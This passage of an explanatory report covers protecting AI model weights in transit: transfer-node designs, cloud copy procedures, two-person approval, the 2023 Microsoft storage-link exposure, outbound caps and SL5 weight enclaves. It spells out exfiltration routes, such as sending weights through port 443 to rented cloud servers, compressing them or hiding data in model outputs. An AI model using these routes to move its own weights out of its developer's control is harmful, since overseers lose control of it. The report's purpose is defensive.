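At that speed, the 2-terabyte model takes 22 hours to transfer over a single connection. A 10-gigabit-per-second link without losses could carry it in 27 minutes. Using several connections in parallel raises the limit, which is one reason to use GridFTP.

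Firewalls are a common cause of packet loss. Many share traffic among several slow processors, which suits an office with thousands of small connections. But a large transfer arrives in fast bursts at a single processor, and the firewall drops packets if it has too little memory to hold them. Firewalls can also slow transfers by altering packets. At Pennsylvania State University, one firewall setting changed a field that controls how much data can be in transit at once. Turning the setting off made incoming transfers nearly 5 times as fast and outgoing ones close to 12 times as fast.

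When control and data use separate connections, the control connection may be idle while a large file moves. Zurawski and colleagues have seen firewalls stop tracking such a connection, typically after 5 to 15 minutes, and leave it hanging.

A Science DMZ avoids these problems by putting the nodes next to the router that connects the institution to outside networks. The router filters traffic by address and port, so transfers do not go through the general firewall. The nodes run transfer software but no email, document editors or other office programs. Separate computers run perfSONAR, a toolkit that tests the path regularly, because a fault like ESnet's can go unnoticed for months.

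### The objection to bypassing the firewall

Network administrators often dislike this arrangement because many organisations require a firewall in front of anything important, and putting the most valuable files outside it looks reckless. Zurawski and colleagues, who teach the design, acknowledge "lots of heartburn" over it.

Dart and colleagues argue that a firewall adds little here. To let a transfer through, a firewall administrator asks for two addresses and a range of ports. The firewall then checks only those, and a router can do the same without dropping packets it should let through. The nodes are also easier to defend than office computers because they run so few programs. Dart and colleagues want an intrusion detection system, which watches traffic for signs of attack, whether or not there is a firewall. ESnet's *The Science DMZ Architecture and Security* presents the separate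 zone as a security measure in its own right because it keeps the risks of bulk transfer apart from other risks.

This argument is fairly convincing for the data ports, since a firewall could not inspect the contents of an encrypted file anyway. It is less convincing for port 443, which on a current Globus node leads to a web server with a management interface, open by default to any address. A web server gives an attacker much more to exploit than a program that only copies files.

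AI developers also have less need for the speed. Zurawski and colleagues show a path that ran almost 20 times slower through a firewall than around it. With the same slowdown on a 10-gigabit link, the 2-terabyte copy would take about nine hours. That is far too slow for someone moving petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), but a company that sends a new model to a cloud provider every few weeks could probably keep its firewall and accept the delay.

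### Measured speeds

In 2022 three US national laboratories used the design to copy 7.3 petabytes of climate data, about 4,000 times as much as in the running example. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team copied almost 29 million files from Lawrence Livermore in California to both Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The team had a deadline because the service contract for Livermore's storage was due to end that September.

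All three laboratories had network links of at least 100 gigabits a second, enough in theory to make both copies in two weeks. But Livermore's storage could supply only about 1.5 gigabytes a second, so reading everything twice would have taken 116 days. The team therefore read most files once and sent them to one laboratory, which passed them on to the other at speeds that peaked above 7.5 gigabytes a second. A script switched destinations whenever one site closed for maintenance.

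The work took 77 days. Lacinski and colleagues report an overall rate of about 1.5 gigabytes a second to each site. Dividing the data by the full 77 days, halts included, gives about 1.2. (The paper's gigabyte is the binary one, 7% larger than the decimal unit, and its 7.3 petabytes are 8.2 in decimal units.)

The team recorded 4,086 faults in the 3,881 transfers that had error records, though almost three-quarters of those transfers had none and one had 410. Globus dealt with most faults by retrying, but people sometimes had to step in, as in April, when unreadable files and a trial-and-error attempt to speed up Livermore's storage held up the work. After some failures, the team found it quicker to resend everything than to have the slow storage check what had already arrived.

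This is good evidence that the design can move large amounts of data reliably, but it doesn't show how well the design resists attack, since attackers have little reason to steal climate data that the laboratories already distribute to researchers.

For the running example, 2 terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the shortest possible times are

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds at 10 gigabits a second

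16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second

Transfer speeds vary widely in practice. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) once fetched weather data through a server behind its firewall at 1 to 2 megabytes a second. Dart and colleagues report that the rate rose to 395 megabytes a second after NOAA set up a dedicated node with Globus outside the firewall. The tool, server and network path all changed at once, so the firewall's effect can't be isolated. The tool alone can make a large difference. On the path from Berkeley to Argonne, the common copying program scp reached 140 megabits a second, while GridFTP with eight connections reached 6.6 gigabits a second. The systems at both ends also matter. Chard et al. found that downloads from the Research Data Archive, a collection of weather and climate data, averaged only 15.5 megabits a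 second, though the same archive could send files to a well-equipped supercomputer centre at over 1 gigabyte a second.

| Rate | Where | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits/s | Theoretical | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 7.5 gigabytes/s | Oak Ridge to Argonne, peak | 4 minutes |
| 1.5 gigabytes/s | Livermore's storage | 21 minutes |
| 10 gigabits/s | Theoretical | 26 minutes 40 seconds |
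| 6.6 gigabits/s | Berkeley to Argonne, GridFTP | 40 minutes |
| 395 megabytes/s | NOAA, new node | 84 minutes |
| 140 megabits/s | Berkeley to Argonne, scp | 32 hours |
| 15.5 megabits/s | Research Data Archive, average | 12 days |
| 1–2 megabytes/s | NOAA, old server | 12 to 23 days |

A fast connection helps a thief as much as it helps the owner. At 100 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the whole model before most security teams had read the first alarm.

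### What an attacker gains from each machine

An attacker who takes over the portal can copy the weights even though they are not stored there, because the portal has credentials for creating shares and granting access. The attacker could use the same 42 lines of code to put the weights in a new folder, enter their own email address as the recipient and download the files. If the address has no Globus identity, Globus creates one. The nodes would handle this like any other transfer.

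The damage is still smaller than with an old-style portal. The attacker gets no passwords and can reach only files that the portal's credentials cover. They also cannot use the portal to erase the records that Globus and the nodes keep, although investigators would probably read those records only after the attacker had taken the weights.

Taking over Globus would be harder but would give an attacker more. The service has no access to the data channel, according to *Efficient and Secure Transfer*, and Globus' *FAQs* state that it holds only temporary credentials. But an attacker who controlled it could, without reading the traffic, instruct a node to send files to their own machine or issue tokens in the names of real users. They could also report that checksums matched when they did not. The attack could affect more than one company, since Lacinski and colleagues put the number of local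 Globus agents in the tens of thousands.

Globus (2019) says institutions can change or revoke access policies at any time, but this helps only once somebody has noticed the attack. Until then, the best protection is a router rule that Globus cannot alter and that lets the data ports exchange traffic only with the partner's addresses. The router will then block a diverted transfer whatever instruction the node has received. A more patient attacker might use the software updates instead. The nodes install signed updates from Globus's repository, so someone with the signing key could get malicious code onto them, much as the LiteLLM code reached Mercor.

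A node is the most damaging machine for an attacker to control. It reads files directly from storage and has a fast connection to the outside, so an attacker with full control of it can probably steal everything it can read. They can also alter a file before the node computes the checksum, and the checksums at both ends will still match. The node's own logs are little help, since the attacker can delete them. If there are several nodes, they all need the same deployment key to protect their shared settings, so an attacker who breaks into one gets the key for all of them.

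The router's filter would still stop the attacker from using the data ports to reach a stranger's machine, but port 443 leaves a gap. Each node has to contact Globus, fetch its settings and download updates from Amazon's cloud, so Globus tells administrators to allow outgoing connections to Amazon's range of addresses. Anyone can rent a server in that range, and the attacker could send the 2 terabytes to one through port 443.

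A compromise of any one of these systems could expose readable weights. The research design separates permission from data movement but gives no one the job of holding the keys, which made sense for data that laboratories wanted to share.

### What secret weights would need

By default, Globus authenticates the data channel but does not encrypt it. A developer should turn encryption on, though this probably slows the transfer. Encrypting the channel protects the files only while they travel between the nodes.

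The developer therefore needs to encrypt the weights on another machine before they reach the nodes, and keep the key where the portal, Globus and the nodes cannot get it. The key holder must not accept a Globus token as proof of identity, or an attacker who controls Globus gets the key too. Two-person approval would help, provided the software enforcing it runs outside the portal and under a different administrator.

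Globus can accept logins from Google or ORCID, a registry of researchers, and can share files with people who have no account at the institution. For weights, the developer would have to accept only the two companies' own logins and turn off sharing by email and downloads by browser. It could also remove the uploader's permission to change the weights once the submission is complete, as Globus's data publication service does for datasets. This would make it harder to swap the weights between approval and transfer.

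Port 443 is harder to fix. The developer could pass control traffic through a relay that allows only the services a node needs, if the Globus software works with one, or it could replace Globus. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has its own file transfer service, and commercial clouds offer equivalents. But a developer that runs its own directing service has to secure and patch it, and avoiding that work was one reason for the design.

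The node needs to send its logs elsewhere as soon as it writes them. The ordinary transfer log covers about five weeks. Globus also sells a "high assurance" version, which records every login and file access and keeps the records for 90 days, but by default these are also stored on the node. File names in the logs can themselves be sensitive, since they might include the name of an unreleased model.

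A signed manifest would catch an altered file that a checksum comparison misses, and an outbound cap would slow an attacker who had found a way to send files out. But a developer who can make only one change should encrypt the files before they reach the nodes. Of these measures, only encryption still protects the weights after a node is compromised, and it hardly changes the transfer because nodes copy encrypted bytes the same way as any others.

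## Copying weights between two cloud accounts

Developers that already keep their weights with a commercial cloud company often do not need data transfer nodes. If the provider that will run the model has an account at the same company, the weights only have to move from one account to the other. The cloud company manages the fast network, and the developer mostly has to set permissions.

Suppose the developer keeps its 2 terabytes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the provider has a separate AWS account. AWS stores files in containers called buckets. The developer creates a bucket just for this transfer, puts only encrypted files in it, and lets the provider's copying program fetch them. The ten steps below would be much the same at Google or Microsoft, though the product names differ.

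### 1. Encrypt the weights under a key the developer keeps

The large cloud companies encrypt stored files by default, but the storage service decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. A customer gets more control by keeping the main key in its own hardware, which the cloud has to contact whenever it needs the key. The customer can then block the cloud's access to the key at any time. AWS calls this an external key store, and Google's version is the External Key Manager. While the connection works, the cloud's machines still handle the decrypted file, and a cloud administrator might be able to read it.

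For secret weights, the developer should encrypt the file on its own machine before uploading it. A program generates a random 32-byte data key for this transfer only, splits the file into 250,000 pieces of 8 megabytes and encrypts each piece separately. It has to split the file because AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one run. Each piece also needs a different starting number, because reusing one with the same key can expose parts of both pieces and let an attacker forge new ones. The piece's position in the file can serve as its starting number, as long as the key is new for every transfer. AES-GCM adds a 16-byte tag to each piece, 4 megabytes in all, and anyone who decrypts a piece can tell from the tag whether it has been changed.

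The developer then encrypts the data key with a main key that never leaves a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. The module should be in the developer's building or with a company that has no other role in the transfer.

Anyone who copies the bucket now gets 2 terabytes of encrypted data that they can't read without the data key. The weak point is the machine that encrypted the weights, because an attacker who controls it can read both the weights and the key.

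### 2. Write a signed manifest

RAND's guide recommends using hashes, checksums and digital signatures to check that nobody has altered the weights. It does not describe a method for doing this, although the choice of method matters for a file this large.

Each step of SHA-256 depends on the one before, so several processor cores cannot share the work of hashing a file. A core that hashes 1 gigabyte a second would need 33 minutes for 2 terabytes. If the hash does not match, the provider knows only that there is a fault somewhere in the data and may have to copy everything again.

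A hash tree avoids both problems. The program hashes each of the 250,000 pieces, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one 32-byte hash remains, called the root. That takes 18 rounds, because

2¹⁷ = 131,072 < 250,000 < 262,144 = 2¹⁸

Changing any piece changes the root. To check a single piece, the provider needs only the root and at most 18 other hashes (576 bytes). It can check pieces in any order and in parallel, and copy again only the ones that fail. The program has to hash pieces of the file differently from pairs of hashes, or an attacker could pass off a pair of hashes as a piece of the file. Developers who split a model into several hundred smaller files get much of the same benefit from an ordinary hash of each file.

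The manifest lists every file with its size and two roots, one for the encrypted version and one for the decrypted version. The copying program can check the encrypted version's root without the key. The manifest should also name the recipient and the model version. Otherwise an attacker could substitute an older model with its own valid signature, and the provider would accept it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format and a tool for signing models in this way. The tool hashes the files in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change. The signer can use an ordinary private key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login and records it in a public log. The log is useful for open models because developers can monitor it for signatures they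 did not make. For an unreleased model, the log would publicly reveal who had signed something and when, so a private key in the hardware security module is the better choice.

### 3. Get two people to approve the transfer

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system for any employee who needs access to model weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a justification, and a second person has to authorise the request at the time. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs a second person's approval.

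*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, has a similar rule. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach the top of RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029. The rule comes from control AC-3(2) in a US government catalogue of security controls, which requires two authorised people to approve selected actions and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. For operations on weights, the draft adds that at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of five staff clearances. According to the draft, the rule is needed because private companies have a limited ability to vet their staff against sophisticated adversaries.

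Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways to enforce it. One is an approval workflow, a program that waits for both people before it acts. The other is split knowledge, in which each person holds half of a secret. To split a 32-byte key K, a program generates 32 random bytes A and computes

B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person gets A, the other gets B, and B ⊕ A gives K again. Either half alone is just a random number and reveals nothing about K. An administrator who can edit the approval program might simply remove the check, but a split key has no check to remove. It does have other drawbacks. If either person loses a half, the key is gone, and the machine that joins the halves briefly holds the whole key.

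Both approvals should cover the specific manifest and recipient, because a general approval to "send the model" would let a colleague change the destination afterwards. The system that issues credentials and the system that releases keys should each check both approvals independently.

None of these measures stops two people who conspire, or an approver who agrees to everything. Anthropic's 2025 standard also left out of scope "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic did not claim that its measures as a whole would stop them.

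### 4. Issue a scoped credential

The provider's program now needs permission to read the bucket. The developer can give it a cross-account role or a pre-signed link.

A role is a named set of permissions in the developer's account that a program in another account can borrow. The developer specifies which files the role can read and which program can borrow it. The program proves its identity to AWS and receives temporary credentials, which last an hour by default.

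A pre-signed link is a web address containing a signature that lets anyone who opens it download a file without logging in. Someone with permission to read the file creates the link. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* calls such links "bearer tokens" because anyone who has one can use it.

| | Cross-account role | Pre-signed link |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A program the developer has named | Anyone who has the link |
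| What it covers | A list of files and actions | One action on one file |
| How long it lasts | One hour by default | Up to 7 days, but no longer than the credentials that signed it |
| Who can create it | An administrator of the developer's account | Anyone with valid credentials, though it works only if they can read the file themselves |

A link's expiry time gives limited protection. AWS checks it only when a request begins, so somebody who starts downloading the 2 terabytes a second before the deadline can finish. A user whose connection drops after the deadline cannot restart the download. People can also use a link as often as they like before it expires. If the link is for uploading, the new file replaces any existing file of the same name, which could be the model.

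A company can set a shorter time limit on a link than the one its creator chose. AWS's *Additional guardrails* gives an organisation-wide rule that refuses any link more than 15 minutes old. The rule exempts accounts with a certain label, so the company also has to control who can attach it.

The role is better than a link for transferring weights. A thief could also use the role's temporary credentials, but they expire quickly, and the developer can set the bucket to refuse requests from outside the provider's network. A link may be good enough for sending one small log to an auditor with no AWS account. Neither method protects against a dishonest employee of the provider, who can abuse the access while staying within the permission the developer granted.

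### 5. Open a private path

AWS services have public internet addresses by default, so a machine that uses them needs an internet connection, which a thief could also use to send the weights out. A private endpoint removes the need for that connection. According to AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3*, a machine in a customer's private cloud network can reach the storage service through a gateway endpoint at no extra charge. Machines in the customer's own building need another type, called an interface endpoint. If the two accounts were at different cloud companies, the weights would have to cross the internet or a leased line.

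The endpoint keeps outsiders away from the traffic but does not check where an insider sends the files. One of the developer's engineers could open a personal AWS account, set up a bucket that accepts her work login, and copy the weights into it over the private path.

A service perimeter is meant to stop an engineer from copying weights to a cloud account outside the company. On AWS, it starts with an organisation-wide rule that denies every action on storage the company does not own, whatever permissions the engineer has. That rule covers only the company's own logins, so she could still use a personal login on the company's network. AWS therefore recommends a second rule, on the private endpoint, that allows a request only if both the login and the bucket belong to the company. The second rule does not affect requests that bypass that endpoint.

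Google Cloud draws a perimeter around a set of accounts and allows a copy between two buckets only if both are inside. The perimeter works independently of the permission system, so it can also block someone using a stolen credential from an unknown network, or a stranger who finds a bucket made public by mistake. A developer can first run the perimeter in a trial mode that records what it would have blocked. This seems wise, since the developer may well have forgotten some of its legitimate transfers.

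If the provider fetches the file, the developer has to open one bucket to the provider's network, but it can still ban its own staff from copying anything out, without exception. If the developer sends the file instead, it has to make an exception to that ban. AWS writes this exception in two parts. The first exempts the provider's bucket by name, and the second denies access unless the bucket belongs to the provider's account. Without the second part, if the provider deleted its bucket, a stranger could create one with the same name and receive the next model.

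On Google Cloud, a developer should set a rule that allows only this transfer, rather than use a "perimeter bridge", which gives both sides equal access to each other's projects.

Perimeters have gaps. Google Cloud's perimeter does not block outside services on the internet or cover all of Google's own services. It can also leak metadata such as bucket names, so a bucket should not be named after an unreleased model. Some of AWS's organisation-wide rules do not protect files in the account that manages the organisation, so that account is a bad place to store weights. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes the controls as coarse and not a replacement for detailed permissions. An administrator who can edit a perimeter can also open it, so changes to it should also require two people.

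### 6. Copy the files

The provider's program fetches many pieces of the weights at once and writes them to its own storage. At 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes 27 minutes and finishes well before a one-hour credential expires. Below about 4.4 gigabits a second, the program would have to request new credentials partway through. Like Globus, it can resume after a failure.

An attacker who controls the copying program could still damage the encrypted copy, so the developer should keep the original until the provider has checked what arrived.

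A developer that followed the SL5 draft could not copy the weights this way, because the draft allows no connection between the protected network and outside networks. If a transfer would exceed the outbound cap on the weight enclave, the zone where machines handle the weights, the files have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. Carrying 2 terabytes on a disk is easy, but the draft acknowledges that the rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

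### 7. Verify what arrived

The provider first checks the signature on the manifest, using a public key that the developer gave it earlier through a separate channel. If the public key comes with the files, an attacker can replace the files, the signature and the key together.

Next the program compares the model version and recipient with what it expected, and checks every piece against the root. It should reject damaged files and also any file the manifest doesn't list, because an extra script in the model's folder might run when somebody loads the model. If one piece fails, the program fetches that 8-megabyte piece again.

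AWS can compare checksums, including SHA-256, when a customer uploads a file through a pre-signed link. This helps catch a bad copy early, but the checksums are unsigned, so the provider still needs the manifest.

### 8. Release the key and open the files

At this point the provider cannot read anything it has received, and the developer can cancel the transfer by withholding the key. Once the provider reports that the roots match, the developer's key holder checks the two approvals, encrypts the data key with the public key of the machine that will run the model, and sends it. The key holder can also require attestation of that machine's software before sending the key.

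The provider decrypts the file and compares it with the second root in the manifest. It then has to load the model, which can itself be dangerous if the file is in the wrong format.

Many older models are saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions can call any function the file names. An attacker can use this to add a command that downloads malicious software as soon as somebody opens the file. The model may still load and work normally, so the victim notices nothing.

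Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, stores weights without any executable code, so an attacker cannot use the format itself to call a function. The file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, dimensions, number format and position of each table of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights themselves. A bug in the program that reads the file could still be a risk. The provider should accept weights only in a format like this and separately review any code that comes with the model.

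A valid signature proves only where a file came from, so a signed pickle file can still contain malicious code if an attacker added it before the developer signed the file. The safetensors format keeps out malicious code, but the weights themselves can still be malicious, for example if the model was trained on poisoned data.

### 9. Revoke access

The developer removes the provider's program from the list of programs that can assume the role. This prevents the program from getting new credentials, but the ones it already has keep working until they expire, unless the developer blocks them too. A pre-signed link stops working when the credentials that signed it do, even if its own expiry date is later. The developer should then close the exception in its service perimeter, which is easy to forget because leaving it open causes no errors.

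Revocation protects against someone who steals the provider's login next month. It does nothing about the copy the provider already has.

### 10. Record the deletion

The developer deletes the encrypted copy from the transfer bucket. If the bucket keeps old versions, an ordinary delete command only hides the file, so the developer has to delete the versions as well.

Destroying every copy of the data key is quicker and more thorough than deleting the encrypted file. It makes any surviving copy of the file unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. The developer can do this only when neither side needs the encrypted file again and the provider destroys its copy of the key too.

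The record should give the hash and location of what the developer deleted, when it was deleted and who approved the deletion. When the contract ends, the provider should produce the same record for its copy of the weights. The developer can inspect its own bucket, but it has to rely mostly on the provider's statement that the provider's copy is gone, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

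### The Microsoft storage link of 2023

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft shared models through a link without taking most of these steps. They published image-recognition code on GitHub, a public website for software, with instructions to download the models from a link to Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. The link contained a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, Azure's equivalent of the signature in a pre-signed link.

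Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, 19 times as much as in the running example. The link also gave full control, so anyone who had it could read, overwrite or delete files. It was valid until 6 October 2051.

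The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. The Stack reported that Wiz recovered credentials for Azure, Slack and several other services from a small part of the data.

Microsoft (2023) confirms that the link was too permissive and exposed the backups, but gives no total size, so the 38-terabyte figure comes only from Wiz. Microsoft adds that both employees had left and that no customer data or other internal services were at risk. This is consistent with Wiz's list of passwords if those passwords no longer worked, but Microsoft does not say that they didn't. Neither company reported that anyone else had misused the link, but this is weak reassurance because Azure records the use of such links only if the customer has turned on logging for the account.

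The first version of the link expired on 5 October 2021, and the next day somebody replaced it with one that would last 30 years. Microsoft's scanner later found the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

Step 4 alone would have prevented the exposure, because a credential that only allowed people to read the published models would not have let them read the backups or change any files. A storage account that held only public files, like the dedicated bucket in the procedure, would also have protected the backups. Microsoft now recommends an expiry of an hour or less, which suits a transfer between two companies but not a public download that people use for years.

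Encrypting the backups under a separate key would have kept them secret, but an attacker could still have deleted them or replaced the models. Wiz points out that the models were pickle files, so a replacement could have run malicious code on the computer of anyone who followed Microsoft's instructions. A signed manifest would have let users who checked it detect the replacement, and a format like safetensors would have blocked this way of running code even for users who didn't check.

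Microsoft and Wiz disagree about how much SAS tokens themselves are to blame. Microsoft sees no flaw in them and says that people have to create and handle them properly. Wiz considers the type in this link, an account SAS, unsafe for sharing files with outsiders. A user's browser fetches the account's main key and signs the token locally, so Azure has no record of it. To cancel the token, an administrator has to replace the main key, which also breaks every other token signed with it. Microsoft replies, in effect, that customers can tie tokens to a policy on the server and cancel them that way, but this works for a different type of token, which Wiz also recommends, and not for an account SAS.

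Wiz's argument is stronger, because the design also makes two-person approval impossible to enforce. Approval software cannot stop a token that someone creates without contacting it. To enforce approval, the company would have to keep the account's main key away from individual researchers, so that they had to request each token from another system. Azure did not require whoever renewed the link in October 2021 to get a second person's approval for an expiry date 30 years away.

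## Limiting how much can leave

Permissions sometimes fail, as when the link to Microsoft's storage account stayed open for almost three years. An outbound cap limits the damage by restricting how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time, regardless of who sends it or what permissions they have. Model weights are so large that a developer can let out enough data for ordinary work and still make the theft of a whole model take months. A cap would do little to protect most trade secrets, which are small enough to fit in an email.

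### How long a theft would take

The time needed to copy a file through a cap is

time = size in bits ÷ cap in bits per second

With a cap of 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, copying the 2-terabyte model takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds

or about 185 days. A cap of 10 megabits a second cuts this to 18.5 days, which is still far longer than the few minutes a thief needs on a fast link without a cap. If the extortion gang really took 4 terabytes from Mercor, a 10-megabit cap would have stretched the theft to 37 days.

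The delay mainly helps if somebody notices the theft before it ends. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume for simplicity that the defender has the same chance p of noticing on each day. The thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is then

(1 − p)ᵀ

If p is 2%, the thief succeeds 2.4% of the time with the 1-megabit cap and 69% of the time with the 10-megabit cap. The assumption is crude, because a thief who goes unnoticed for the first month may be using a method that the monitoring can't detect at all. Even then, the delay makes the stolen model less useful, since the developer may well have replaced it after six months. Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so stopping a theft halfway prevents most of the harm.

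The developer has to add up the caps on all its copies of the model. If it runs copies in ten zones, each with its own 1-megabit cap, an attacker who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 18.5 days.

### How much output the cap has to allow

A cap lower than the model's legitimate output would cut off users. Brown and colleagues imagine a user who receives ten 500-word pages a day. At about 6 bytes a word, that is 30,000 bytes a day, or an average of 2.8 bits a second. The table shows how many such users a cap could serve if they spread their requests evenly over the day.

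| Cap | Text users it could serve | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit/s | 360,000 | 185 days |
| 10 megabits/s | 3.6 million | 18.5 days |
| 100 megabits/s | 36 million | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit/s | 360 million | 4.4 hours |

The real numbers of users would be lower, because traffic peaks at busy hours and web formatting adds to its volume. Images would lower them much further. If each user also receives one 1-megabyte image a day, the 10-megabit cap serves only about 105,000 people. A developer therefore can't get months of delay by capping the machines that serve a popular product, but it could for an unreleased model that only its own staff use.

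The delay that the developer wants sets an upper limit on the cap:

legitimate output ≤ cap ≤ size ÷ (margin × delay)

The margin is necessary because a thief can compress the weights before sending them, which could cut the transfer time from months to days, according to Brown and colleagues. If the developer wants a delay of 90 days and chooses a margin of 10, the cap can be at most 0.2 megabits a second, enough for about 74,000 text users. If the model's legitimate output is greater than that, no cap meets both conditions, and the developer has to accept a shorter delay or reduce the output.

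A thief might also hide stolen data in the model's answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) concludes that checks on the output can reduce how much data leaves this way but cannot stop it entirely.

### Secrets too small for a cap

The same formula shows that a cap does little to protect small files. The sizes below for the notes, the log and the training examples are only illustrations.

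| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit/s | At 10 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| Page of notes on a training method | 3 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Evaluation log | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Commissioned training examples | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 18.5 days |

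The worst case for a developer that has just sent its weights to a cloud provider is a leaked decryption key. If an encrypted copy remains in a transfer bucket outside the capped zone, an attacker who has downloaded it needs only the 32-byte key to read the model, so the cap gives no protection. This is another reason to delete encrypted copies promptly and to keep their keys where machines in the zone can't read them.

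For the other small secrets, a developer must rely on permissions, monitoring and limits on who can read them. Lowering the cap further would block useful work long before the cap was low enough to protect a page of notes.

### Anthropic's caps

Anthropic announced outbound caps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than its earlier models had. It called the caps "preliminary" and, in the accompanying report, described them as experimental, whereas many of its other new controls followed established practice at security-conscious organisations.

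The caps were apparently not yet low enough to provide the long delays in the table. Anthropic wrote that it expected, over time, to reach limits that would make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Setting a cap had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also described the caps as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which it said it might eventually have to do.

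In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed the caps first among ten notable controls. It no longer called them preliminary, though it did not call them complete. It claimed only that they made stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, which is more modest than the goal it had set in 2025. States and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. One result was that Anthropic's computing clusters now also block all outbound traffic by default. Combined with a cap on how much data can leave, this means a thief has to find a permitted destination and then send the weights there slowly.

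Anthropic's descriptions of the caps don't give the limits or any results from simulated thefts, so outsiders can't tell whether copying Claude's weights would take hours or months.

It is also unclear whether the caps extend to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds also offer Claude. In 2025 Anthropic required partners that run its models to have security equivalent to its own and named nine controls, including audit logs and penetration tests. Outbound caps were not among them, although the list may not have been exhaustive. If a partner has no cap, a thief can take the weights from that partner at full speed.

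### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues for resisting the most capable states, gives caps a larger role. It places the weights inside two boundaries. The outer one surrounds the isolated SL5 Network, and the inner one surrounds the weight enclaves, where machines train the model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internals. Staff cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program must pass tests and be signed before it enters.

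The draft requires that hardware enforce the cap on data leaving each enclave. An attacker who takes over a server can change a limit set in its software, but can't make a slow physical connection carry more data. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to work even when nobody detects the attack. They also ask developers to test regularly whether data can get out.

The cap on the network is of little use if data can leave the building another way. The draft therefore bans wireless devices from the equipment rooms and requires shielding against radio signals. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of these rooms run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted.

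All this depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers will need other controls where it is not true. It might not be true for the main use they have in mind, which is a company whose models do most of its AI research. Suppose 10,000 copies of the model each write 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token. Together they produce

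10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000 bytes a second

or 16 megabits a second. A cap that allows this would let a thief copy the 2 terabytes in under 12 days.

The draft suggests removing the reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up 90% of the output, this reduces the flow to 1.6 megabits a second and increases the time to 116 days. Developers can also summarise results inside the enclave, or move programs that need a lot of the model's data into it. Another suggestion is to send out only experiment plans, which less capable models outside would carry out. This would reduce the outgoing data the most, but the weaker models would presumably do some of the work less well.

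The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open what the cap should be and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The latest update is dated 4 June 2026 and is still version 0.1, according to a copy of Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, held on a private server. In that version, the *security architecture* page still restricts each enclave to one physical facility and requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the cap.

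### Links between buildings

The SL5 Network can cover several sites, such as a data centre and a distant office. The draft requires traffic between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different makers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one maker's product still has to defeat the other. This follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Each device must also meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment.

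Using devices from two makers is safer than relying on one, but both makers may buy the same chip or use the same software library, and a single flaw could then affect both devices. The encryption also does not stop an attacker who controls a computer at either end. Shutting down the link when a device fails is the safe response, but it cuts off the site, and the draft leaves open how to provide spares.

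Weight enclaves in different buildings cannot use a direct network link, even with these devices. A small file could presumably pass between them through the outer network, within the cap, but a full copy of the weights has to travel on a disk.

### Training across several sites
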